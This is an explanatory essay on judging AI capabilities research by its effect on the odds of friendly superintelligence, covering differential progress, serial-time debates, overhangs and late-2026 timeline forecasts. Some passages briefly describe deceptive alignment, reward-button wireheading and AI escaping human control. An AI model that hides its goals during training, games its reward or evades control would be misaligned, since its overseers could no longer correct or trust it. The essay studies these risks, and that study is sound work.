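# Judging AI capabilities research by whether it leads to friendly or unfriendly superintelligence

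## What does it mean to judge AI research by where it leads?

Capabilities research is work that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost. People mostly judge it by immediate results, such as a higher test score or a cheaper product. They can also judge it by whether it raises or lowers the chance that AI far more capable than any human, if it arrives, will be good for people. By this standard, a dull advance can be worth more than a brilliant one, which may be worthless or harmful. The idea took shape around 2001, when a few writers began to argue that the order in which humanity develops its technologies may matter as much as whether it develops them.

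### Friendly, unfriendly and aligned

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a tool for forecasting AI progress, defines it almost the same way. Today's strongest models beat experts at some tasks but do poorly on others, so none is superintelligent.

The term "friendly" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length paper for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He meant AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, once it is advanced enough to make real-world plans. He defined the term by the AI's behavior and left open what inner design would produce it. A friendly superintelligence, then, is one whose existence leads to a good outcome for people, while an unfriendly one leads to human extinction or permanent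 loss of control.

An unfriendly AI could destroy humanity without being hostile, as a side effect of trying to do something else, according to GreaterWrong's encyclopedia entry *friendly artificial intelligence*. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of an AI that trains on the problem of making humans smile and might acquire a goal that it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A weak system is neither friendly nor unfriendly in this sense, even if it is rude, biased or broken, because it lacks the power to determine anyone's future.

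Researchers now speak more often of "aligned" AI than of "friendly" AI, and the two words differ in meaning. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) cites an early use by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 2014 called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". It also quotes Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who soon afterwards applied "aligned" to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. The term is now often used in a weaker sense, in which alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. It is part of safety research, which covers all technical work meant to reduce harm from AI, such as monitoring a model or keeping it away from systems it could damage.

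Because "aligned" describes a system and "friendly" describes how things turn out, an aligned AI can still lead to an unfriendly outcome. An AI that faithfully carries out a tyrant's wishes is aligned with the tyrant, but the result may be terrible for everybody else. A single success at alignment also doesn't settle the outcome, because of what Nielsen calls the stability problem: one developer's system may respect human values while an enemy's does not. He adds that small teams with modest resources can often outdo what took an enormous team a few years earlier.

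### How developers make a model, and how models could make the next one

Developers train today's leading models in two main stages, pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with billions or more of adjustable numbers, predicts what comes next in a huge quantity of text and other data, one small piece at a time. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the right answers would have been slightly more probable. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but hasn't been trained for any particular job. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as answering a question or repairing a piece of software. A person, another model or an automatic check scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

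Developers choose the data and the scoring at both stages, then test the model to find out what they got. They don't write its goals into it line by line. The worry that the scoring may not match what developers intend is an old one. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper describes a case close to reinforcement learning, in which an AI that works for presses of a "reward button" ends up filling the solar system with ever-larger records of its own total reward.

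The models also help to make their successors. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that AI systems have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a central operation in neural networks, and that they help write code for new systems and run experiments to improve them. In the full version of this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. The statistician I. J. Good described this prospect in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed humans at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Progress would be explosive only if improvements sped up research faster than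 further improvements became harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from empirical evidence that this could happen if AI handled the whole research cycle, from choosing questions to testing the finished system.

### From Friendly AI to differential progress

*Creating Friendly AI* is mostly about design, but in its last chapter, on policy, Yudkowsky asks how fast AI should advance relative to other things. He rejects relinquishment, the proposal to give up AI, because it would require a worldwide unity that does not exist, and computing power would keep growing until some less scrupulous group could build AI anyway. He prefers "selective support", which means speeding up the technology you want to come first. Even one supporter can help a little, whereas a ban does nothing until its backers have enough political power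 to impose it.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this sort of thinking into a general policy he called differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He argues that bans are weak protection. If a technology is feasible and commercially attractive, somebody will probably develop it, and a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. But people can influence the rate of development and perhaps the sequence. For example, vaccines should be developed before biological weapons, and defences against tiny self-copying machines should be developed before the machines themselves.

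Bostrom included superintelligence on his list of technologies to promote. He granted that it had dangers of its own, but thought humanity would have to face those "at some point no matter what". He wanted it to come before nanotechnology because it could help with nanotechnology's dangers, while having nanotechnology first would do little about the dangers of superintelligence. Yudkowsky had made the same comparison the year before, and it led both writers to argue for getting AI early, although both were worried about it.

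Nielsen takes that passage as a sign that the 2002 definition is ambiguous. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and he wonders how much such labels reflect what people fear at the time. He also objects that superintelligence would make the nanotechnology problem worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Five further examples show how hard this classification can be.

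- A nuclear force that can survive a first strike threatens devastation, and also deters anyone from starting a war.
- A missile shield protects the country beneath it, and may tempt that country to strike first.
- Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or give companies and governments a hold over individuals.
- Vaccines save lives, but a state that withholds them from an enemy can make them part of a weapon.
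- Geoengineering might limit climate change, or disrupt the Indian monsoon.

Nielsen reports that well-informed people often call one of these cases obvious but disagree about which answer is obvious. He thinks the category works well enough for present technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, but fails for judging the long-run effects of something new, which is where its users need it most. He still supports using the idea, but wants diverse and independent evaluators to revisit each classification regularly. He also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since a front-door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

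In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, extended Bostrom's idea from technologies to knowledge. Their principle of differential intellectual progress puts progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it. For AI, this means that work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should outpace work on capability. AI had looked like the technology to hurry when Bostrom compared it with others in 2002, but comparing two kinds of work within AI made general progress in the field the thing to hold back.

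Brian Tomasik, a writer on the reduction of suffering, accepts the principle with one change. His *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* replaces "risk" with "suffering" in Muehlhauser's definition. He worries, among other things, that sentient beings might suffer inside an AI's own computations, and he expects AI built in a hurry to have fewer safeguards against this. Supporters of transhumanism, the movement for transcending human limits through technology, want to spread sentient life through space. Tomasik counts this as a drawback of the movement because he expects far more suffering to result, while many of its supporters see it as the best reason to survive. He tentatively thinks faster technological progress is probably harmful on balance, with plenty of exceptions, such as the internet making Wikipedia possible. He would like to know how much wisdom a society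 gains for each unit of technology when it grows quickly and when it grows slowly.

### The asymmetry between friendly and unfriendly AI

General progress in AI is treated as a hazard because it may be enough to produce an unfriendly system but not a friendly one. The entry on differential intellectual progress on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, argues that a friendly system requires both artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities) and a theory of how to make it friendly, while an unfriendly system might come from work on general intelligence alone.

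Yudkowsky's version from 2004 sets two lists against each other. To build Friendly AI, its makers must keep a goal stable while the system rewrites itself, choose something good for the system to do, and find a framework for its goals that does not wipe out humanity by default. He called this last task the hard part. Wiping out humanity is the "easier problem", and he gave four ways to do it:

- tack together methods that happen to work, without necessarily understanding why;
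- use a process such as directed evolution, which keeps to no fixed goal;
- master self-improvement in theory without knowing how to choose a goal that does what the programmer thinks it does;
- rely on sheer computing power.

Success requires all three items on the first list, and any one item on the second is enough to cause disaster. If three independent steps each have an 80% chance of going right, the chance that all three do is only about 50%. The first item on the second list is also uncomfortably close to how developers work now.

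The argument can be restated with two dates: *C*, when somebody can build superintelligence, and *A*, when somebody knows how to make one friendly. If *A* comes first, there is a chance of a good outcome, provided the builders know about the solution, accept that they need it and apply it correctly. If *C* comes first, a good outcome depends on luck or on the builders' willingness to wait. Research that brings *C* forward without changing *A* makes a good outcome less likely. Research that brings both forward equally keeps the gap the same, and research that brings *A* forward more than *C* widens the margin of safety.

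The strength of this reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that an AI will probably have harmful goals if its makers give no special thought to them. The entry *friendly artificial intelligence* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, argues that human values are complex and that simple-sounding moral words conceal much of that complexity, so nobody is likely to be able to program those values in directly. This argument is weaker for a system that learns from a vast record of human writing, although such a system could know what people value without caring about it. The second assumption is that capability and alignment are separate enough for one to advance without the other. If better AI also helps people solve alignment, any change in *C* also changes *A*.

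Even its early proponents differed over the size of the gap. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the work on friendliness to take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours needed for the rest of the AI, so a careful project would be only slightly slower than a careless one. Three years later he called one part of that work the hard part. The asymmetry holds on either estimate, but a project in a race could take on a tenth more work without falling far behind, which it could not do if it had to solve a long unsolved scientific problem.

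### The test, and how a project can affect it

*Existential Risks* contains a rule of thumb that Bostrom named Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. Applied to one research project, and with the fate of superintelligence as the outcome, the rule becomes a subtraction:

value = P(good outcome | project done) − P(good outcome | project not done)

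*P* stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given that". If a project raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 61%, its value is 0.01, or one percentage point. If it lowers the chance, its value is negative, however clever the work. The second term is the chance of a good outcome without the project, in which case other people may well do the same thing a few months later. The difference between the two terms is the project's counterfactual effect.

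The subtraction guards against a mistake that Yudkowsky described in 2001. Suppose one plan carries an unavoidable 20% risk of catastrophe, while a second offers a 5% chance of escaping the danger altogether and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. People who find every such risk equally unacceptable may prefer the second plan because only it offers a chance of complete safety. But its chance of a good outcome is 14.5%, against 80% for the first. People should likewise compare a capabilities project with what would really happen without it, not with a world free of danger.

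A project can change the probability that superintelligence will be friendly in several ways. *Creating Friendly AI* gives examples of most of them. The simplest is that a project may bring superintelligence nearer, which matters if some alignment work takes years and can't be sped up by adding staff. A project can also change how fast safety progresses relative to capability. Yudkowsky's example was that more computing power reduces the skill needed to build AI but not the skill needed to make it friendly. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after AI first becomes feasible, while building one still takes exceptional researchers and before any good programmer could do it.

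The kind of AI matters as well. Yudkowsky thought friendliness was harder to achieve in an AI produced by directed evolution than in one designed by people, so a project that makes directed evolution more competitive does harm even if it doesn't change when superintelligence arrives. It also matters who builds the AI. Yudkowsky argued that a ban would give the lead to fringe groups and rogue states that care less about friendliness. He thought that if computing power were plentiful enough to give careless projects the advantage, humanity might survive with ten leading projects but not with a hundred. Tomasik similarly worries that if only the more reflective people slow down, they will be less likely to win the race.

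These channels can have opposite effects within a single project. A more efficient training method might bring superintelligence some months closer, which counts against it, but also put a careful company ahead of a reckless one, which counts in its favour. People have to estimate the formula's probabilities by judgement, and two well-informed people can disagree about whether the result is above or below zero.

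### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

For most of its history this question was about a distant event, but on 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much closer to the present. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed.

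The main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4%. This acceleration also puts the world five months ahead of the scenario of very rapid progress in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

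The forecast moved this far on one main piece of evidence, so it could move back. Lifland and colleagues say their hurried modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the conclusion. Their simple extrapolations give a range of dates, the latest of which is mid-2028. That date comes from extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work. Lifland and colleagues believe companies are not on track to align an AI researcher of this kind, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development.

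## Does faster progress make friendly superintelligence less likely?

Suppose a project makes AI more capable, and its only effect is that superintelligence arrives sooner. It doesn't favour any company or design, and nobody learns anything about safety from it. Whether this makes a good outcome less likely depends on what people would have done with the lost time. If a bigger workforce could finish alignment research quickly, an earlier arrival might do little harm. But some research consists of discoveries that each depend on the one before, so it needs a minimum amount of calendar time however many people work on it. Researchers call this serial time, and the case against faster progress rests largely on the claim that alignment needs a lot of it.

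### Insights that come one after another

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth would improve the chance of friendly AI. He still considered growth a huge part of human welfare in any future of steady, ordinary progress, but he expected the outcome to depend on a race between friendly and unfriendly AI. Work on friendly AI seemed to him more mathematical and more dependent on insight, above all because of the problem of keeping goals stable while a system improves itself, whereas different teams could develop the pieces of an unfriendly AI at the same time. He concluded that growth helps unfriendly AI more, and that he would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035.

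Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that this argument needs five claims to be true together:

- the friendliness of AI is what matters most for the future;
- AI will come quite soon;
- friendliness depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals;
- the main obstacle to that theory, compared with other AI work, is its serial depth;
- a 1% change in economic activity noticeably affects how many people work on AI in parallel.

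Christiano gave none of the five claims more than an even chance of being true, and he put the chance that all five are true below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting the path to it into enough steps. He thought the claim about timing was irrelevant and the two about theory were the same claim. He put the odds at between 5:1 and 10:1 that the goals of a self-improving AI decide the future, between 2:1 and 4:1 that friendly AI involves problems of insight that are harder to parallelize than the work on unfriendly AI, and 10:1 or better that growth affects AI work. If these three claims were independent, the chance that all are true would be between a half and two-thirds, at least fifty times Christiano's figure.

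Katja Grace, who researches AI forecasting, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth favours research that is hard to divide, rather than research that can be done in parallel. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with a self-driving car, for example, has more hours to think. On her view, growth is therefore more like slowing time down than speeding it up. One person can do in sequence what several people would otherwise have shared, without having to start again from ignorance.

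Christiano made the related point that if everything sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only earlier, and nothing important would change. Faster progress matters because some things don't keep pace with it. Economic growth doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and he expected wars and accidents to speed up less than the things people are trying to achieve, so fewer misfortunes would happen for a given amount of progress. He guessed that an extra 1% of productivity in a single year would make the future 0.002% worse if Yudkowsky's story were true, or 0.00002% worse after allowing for how unlikely he thought the story was. He expected the benefit from a lower risk of war to be several orders of magnitude larger.

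These are good replies to an argument about economic growth, but they are much weaker when applied to AI research. A capabilities project speeds up AI specifically. It brings the deadline closer without giving governments more time to prepare, and it helps a safety theorist think faster only if the resulting AI is useful for that theorist's work. Christiano's own rule is that the harm or benefit comes from the difference between what speeds up and what doesn't, which is a reason to examine closely any project that mainly affects AI.

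### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares restated the serial-time argument in 2022 with a simple model. Suppose that aligning a superintelligence takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks that each take at least 25 years, no matter how many people are available.

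If superintelligence is 26 years away and alignment needs 25 years of serial work, humanity has one year to spare. A project that brings superintelligence two years closer leaves 24 years, so alignment fails even if the project also completes all 900 years of parallel work. Soares was answering researchers who defend their work by saying that it produces, for instance, two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability progress. He thinks they are adding up different things, because they use up scarce serial time to gain parallel work, which is not in short supply.

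Losing two years guarantees failure only because of where the model sets the deadline. If superintelligence were 40 years away, the loss would do no harm, and if it were 15 years away, the attempt would fail even without the loss. Nobody knows the true numbers, so a more realistic model might make the deadline equally likely to fall at any time from 20 years before the slowest chunk is finished to 20 years after. Moving the deadline two years earlier would then lower the chance of success from 50% to 45%, which is a serious drop but far from certain failure.

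The model also assumes that there are enough people for the parallel work. If only 20 people did it, the 900 person-years would take them 45 years, but superintelligence would arrive in 30. Suppose an impressive new AI system brought superintelligence two years closer but persuaded another 160 people to join at the start. They would finish the parallel work in five years, and the 25-year chunks would fit into the 28 years that remained. So Soares's conclusion depends on serial work being the bottleneck, as he believes it is.

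Soares draws his reasons from the history of science. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without years of solitary work on the basic concepts. He also thinks technical fields often form around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation learns enough to see the problem while still young enough to approach it differently. If alignment has to go through that cycle three times, a few years won't be enough, however many people take part. Soares expects theoretical work on minds and goals to be the most serial. Observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide, because a thousand people can do it at once.

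Soares gives the same answer to a capabilities researcher who promises to stop at the brink, when there will be a real artificial mind to study and the best scientists will want to study it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that there would then be far more researcher-years, but he still expects very few calendar years. This is partly because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, and partly because AI developers publish so much and guard their secrets so badly.

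One commenter asked why building superintelligence wouldn't also have serial parts. If it does, the date depends on the longest chain of capability work, and a project outside that chain hardly changes the date. Some research that advances both alignment and capabilities would then be harmless by Soares's own reasoning. The commenter supposed that Soares would see few serial steps left on the capability side, since existing methods plus more computing power may be enough. The argument depends heavily on that supposition, because the model assumes a fixed date for superintelligence and doesn't include what determines it.

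Others questioned whether alignment is so serial. One pointed out that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, while engineering work can be split among many people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. A defender of the model replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle; once somebody does, large teams can help. Another commenter thought rough practical methods might be enough, without a complete theory before the deadline. If the methods are good enough for today's systems, those systems can help people improve the methods in time for the next generation. On that view, the methods have to stay ahead of each new generation of AI, and they could still fall behind if new models arrive fast enough.

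### Is a year now worth as much as a year later?

Christiano disagrees with the toy model's assumption that every year counts the same, and in 2023 he gave two reasons why acceleration does less harm than it seems to. One is that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. Making AI look a year more advanced today might bring superintelligence only half a year closer, because investment, chip production, training researchers and building products also take time. The other is that time close to superintelligence is worth more, because companies and governments spend more on safety as the danger becomes obvious, and researchers can study systems like the ones that will matter. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work in 2023 was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe, though he thought the average difference was smaller.

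In his example, a project uses up one year now and returns half a year later on. If a late year is worth twice as much as an early one, the half-year returned exactly offsets the year lost. More generally, if *r* is the fraction of a year returned and *k* is the value of a late year measured in early years, the net effect is *rk* − 1 early years.

| Time that comes back later | Late year worth the same | Late year worth twice as much | Late year worth four times as much |
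| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A quarter of a year | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Half a year | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |

Soares's argument belongs in the column where all years are equal. A researcher halfway through a 25-year chain of research needs the remaining years whether they come early or late, so any net loss of time is harmful. Christiano's argument belongs in a column further to the right. Much of their disagreement is about whether people can do the alignment work that matters only once powerful AI exists, or should have started it long ago.

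In 2023, Christiano thought faster progress had probably changed from good to bad on balance around the time of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, so he didn't use this reasoning to defend acceleration. He guessed that if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but further growth would have been slower because developers would already have used up the easy improvements, and the world would have had longer to respond. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later decide even the progress of 2023 had been beneficial, if it turned out that really good safety work couldn't begin until there were systems in which to study the dangers.

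Two parts of this are open to doubt. The first is whether any of the lost time is regained later. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, reported in the same discussion that a large advance seems to have no effect on the later rate of progress, in AI or in other technologies. If so, none of the time is regained, and the top row of the table applies. The work was preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, so it is only a reason for caution about Christiano's half-year figure. The second is whether people will use late time well. Soares sees no workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities appear. He expects developers either to train against their own warning tools until the warnings disappear, or to realise how much trouble they are in and slow down sharply. He would prefer hard limits on capabilities before that point.

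Much also depends on when the acceleration happens. Speeding up progress by a year in 2010 left decades in which it could slow down again. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project considers it likely that AI able to replace the best human researchers will arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. If it does, there is hardly any time left for progress to slow down again, and a new advance uses up the late time that Christiano values most. His reasoning made early acceleration look better than Soares's did, but it makes acceleration in late 2026 look worse.

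### Using up an overhang

An overhang is unused potential, such as spare computing power or an undiscovered way of getting more out of an existing model. Somebody could exploit it all at once and produce a sudden jump in capability. Capabilities research that uses up the potential gradually would make later progress smoother, even if it makes some of that progress happen sooner.

Kaj Sotala, who used to do research on AI strategy, combined this with the idea that people need real systems to learn from. Sotala's *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* (2022) argues that capabilities research is likely to be slower now than in a future with more computing power and a better understanding of the brain, so doing it now gives alignment researchers more time to work on the right kind of AI. Sotala had given up strategy research because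 everything depended on what advanced AI would look like, and nobody knew. Language models had changed that. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was studying them in the belief that their problems resembled those of more powerful systems. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, gave confident nonsense in reply to questions it couldn't answer. Developers who wanted a trustworthy product had a commercial reason to study that behaviour, and Sotala expected later systems to provide more such lessons.

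John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that most capabilities work involves no attempt to understand how AI works. He compared it to building an engine and learning only whether it runs better or worse than expected. To understand an engine, he said, you open it up and put sensors in it. Sotala answered that you need an engine before you can put sensors in it, and that people had now begun to do this with neural networks.

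Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised a more serious objection in the same exchange. The argument for smoother progress works only if something other than capabilities research is holding AI back. If chips are the limit, inventing better algorithms early gives people practice with weak versions of AI while they wait for the hardware. But if algorithms are the limit, inventing them early just makes superhuman AI arrive sooner, and alignment researchers lose years they could have spent on their work. Byrnes believed that the world already had more than enough computing power for superhuman AI and lacked only the right algorithms, so he expected little smoothing. He allowed for small exceptions, such as software tools that would take months to develop now but only weeks in a decade.

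A commenter on Sotala asked whether it would be better to have ten years to work on alignment, with the right kind of AI available only for the last two, or six years with it available throughout. Let a year with the right kind of AI be worth *m* years without it. The longer period is then worth 8 + 2*m* and the shorter one 6*m*, so they are equal when *m* is 2. Anyone who thinks that access to the right kind of AI more than doubles the value of a year should choose the shorter period. This argument for faster progress is stronger in the early years of a technology than in the later ones. Once researchers have models of the right kind, as another commenter thought they already did in 2022, further advances use up time without making much new work possible.

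The longest attack on the overhang argument is *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture. It responds to Christiano's defence of his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano had written that without the method people would underestimate AI for longer, and that change would be more abrupt when they realised their mistake. Conjecture replied that nobody can remove an overhang without discovering new capabilities. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Only a small circle of people knew about the technique for a few years. Once it became public, companies trained their models to use it, which made them significantly more capable. Conjecture thought the delay between the discovery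 and its spread had usefully slowed progress. It added that no theory tells people which capabilities are safe in which model, so each advance is another gamble.

Conjecture also claimed that a small advance now has a large effect later, because progress is exponential. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, showed that this doesn't follow. If capability *C* grows at a rate proportional to its current level (d*C*/d*t* = *kC*), any single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time. If capability doubles every year, a project that raises it by 10% brings superintelligence about 50 days closer, whether the project happens now or in ten years. The absolute gain grows over time, but only in proportion to capability itself. Shah's rule for estimating the speedup was to ask how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

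The calculation is different if capability speeds up further progress more strongly. One participant in that discussion suggested a hyperbolic model, which in its simplest case makes growth proportional to the square of capability. The time left before capability becomes infinite is then 1/(*kC*), so a 10% jump removes about 9% of the remaining time. That is 1.8 years if 20 years are left, but only about two months if two years are left. Early advances therefore change the date more than later ones in this model, and a world in which AI speeds up AI research may resemble it. Conjecture could still be right about the actual future, even though Shah was right about the model it had drawn.

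The same participant described a case in which using up an overhang would clearly help. Superintelligence is certain to arrive in *X* years, and pressing a button makes half of the remaining capability progress happen at once. Progress then stops for *X*/2 years before continuing exactly as it would have done. Superintelligence still arrives on the same date, but safety researchers get *X*/2 extra years with more advanced systems. A real project comes close to this only if somebody is almost certain to use up the overhang anyway, and the early advance doesn't attract money or produce ideas that speed up later work. In the opposite case, where using up the overhang is all that remains to reach superintelligence, doing so would be disastrous. Real projects fall somewhere between the two. The attention that followed ChatGPT makes the condition about money particularly hard to meet, because impressive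 products attract investors.

### If alignment is easier than people feared

All of this assumes that alignment takes a lot of work. The LessWrong user Noosphere89 came to doubt that, and argued in *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive* (2023) that capabilities research should therefore be considered good on balance rather than bad. Most of Noosphere89's earlier worry concerned deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to keep goals that its developers would otherwise remove. New arguments had persuaded Noosphere89 that this was unlikely. There was also some evidence for the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of mind form roughly the same concepts as people do. If it is true, developers may find it easier to get an AI to pursue what they intend. Noosphere89 now put the risk from AI at 0.1–10% and the chance that alignment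 would be solved by default at 50–70%, but later called the second estimate overconfident.

Some objections concerned the evidence. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, misjudges whether certain groups of stones are safe, a concept that human players handle correctly. Noosphere89 replied that this might be a flaw in one type of network, which better AI would fix. Another commenter observed that two chess players can understand the board the same way and still want opposite results, so an AI could share human concepts without sharing human aims.

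Even if the evidence is as good as Noosphere89 thought, the conclusion doesn't follow. One commenter compared the situation to a disease that has a 50–70% chance of clearing up by itself and otherwise kills the patient. Nobody would stop treatment at those odds. Noosphere89 answered with a bet that has a 70% chance of gaining 1,000 units of welfare and a 30% chance of losing 1,000. Its expected value is +400, which favors taking it. But the bet compares building superintelligence with never building it. A capabilities project usually changes only when superintelligence is built, so the right comparison is between taking the bet now and taking it later, perhaps at better odds.

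Another commenter made that comparison by assuming that the universe will last another 15 billion years and that waiting 20 years lowers the chance of unaligned AI by one percentage point. Waiting would then lose 20 years of a very good future but gain 1% of 15 billion years, or about 150 million years. This result depends entirely on giving the distant future full weight. People alive today would see the trade differently, since many of them would die during the wait.

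Easier alignment makes acceleration less harmful, but it can't by itself make acceleration raise the chance of a good outcome. The date superintelligence arrives doesn't affect whether alignment succeeds if success is certain, or if alignment is so hard that no feasible delay would be enough. Speed matters most between these extremes, where extra years might turn failure into success. Someone who expects alignment to be easy needs a further reason to hurry, such as a danger that grows the longer superintelligence is delayed.

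Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on *AI 2027*, gives several reasons not to go too slowly in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China that would put off superintelligence until about 2040. Alexander's main concerns are that the agreement could collapse, that a country could use hidden chips to build a dangerous AI, and that better chips and algorithms could eventually let almost anyone train one. Those are risks of a negotiated delay, but Alexander adds one that applies to any delay. While people work on alignment, the danger from AI falls, but the world stays exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that a friendly superintelligence might prevent. At some point another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. Alexander thinks that point is decades away, not centuries, and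 worries little about the other dangers over the next five years. If that is right, those dangers are a reason to build superintelligence this century, but not a reason to want it in 2027 rather than 2032.

### What is extra time worth?

Few people have tried to quantify this. In September 2022, a forecaster who knew of no earlier survey on the question asked others how the risk from AI varies with its arrival date. The available figures are personal guesses about different quantities.

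One commenter on Soares's model thought the important period was between understanding the basic shape of advanced AI and having strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of that period was worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. By that estimate, adding a third year to a two-year period is worth about 0.3–0.6%, while adding an eleventh year to a ten-year period is worth only about 0.1%. Another commenter replied that the period is probably negative, because people may build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of, for example through a process like evolution. In that case, there would be no time between understanding and superintelligence to extend.

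Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, implies a much larger value. He thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% under Plan A, which would delay superintelligence by about a decade. If the whole difference came from the delay, each year would be worth more than three percentage points. But the plan also includes open research, inspections and strict control of the AIs, so this figure overstates the value of time alone. Kokotajlo doesn't expect human researchers to solve alignment in a decade without help. He thinks it could take a few years if they first had a very large number of trustworthy AIs with roughly human ability that think a hundred times faster than people.

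Under Plan A, as Alexander describes it, development would continue quickly until the mid-2030s, then pause with AIs at about the level of the best human minds. Those AIs would spend roughly ten years on alignment and other problems. The plan follows Christiano's view that delay is worth most late in development. It is safe only if people can stop at the chosen level, which Soares doubts.

### When AI does the research

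Once AI can do research, companies will be able to run enormous numbers of AI researchers at once. Work that divides easily would then speed up far more than work that doesn't, and the time needed for steps that must happen in sequence would become the main limit on both capabilities and alignment. Trammell (2026) examines this limit on capabilities in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, points out that in standard economic models, research can go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join in. Yet no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

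Trammell identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that many computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more experiments side by side, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each one. The second is that researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work and combine their results, which gets harder as their numbers grow. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share everything they learn. That may produce a large one-time improvement, but there would still be a limit to how many can work usefully at once.

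The speed of an intelligence explosion then depends on how fast people and AIs improve the methods for dividing up research. If those methods improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the explosion happens as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than the supply but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell expects a technological explosion eventually, but says the quantity that would determine its timing has hardly been studied.

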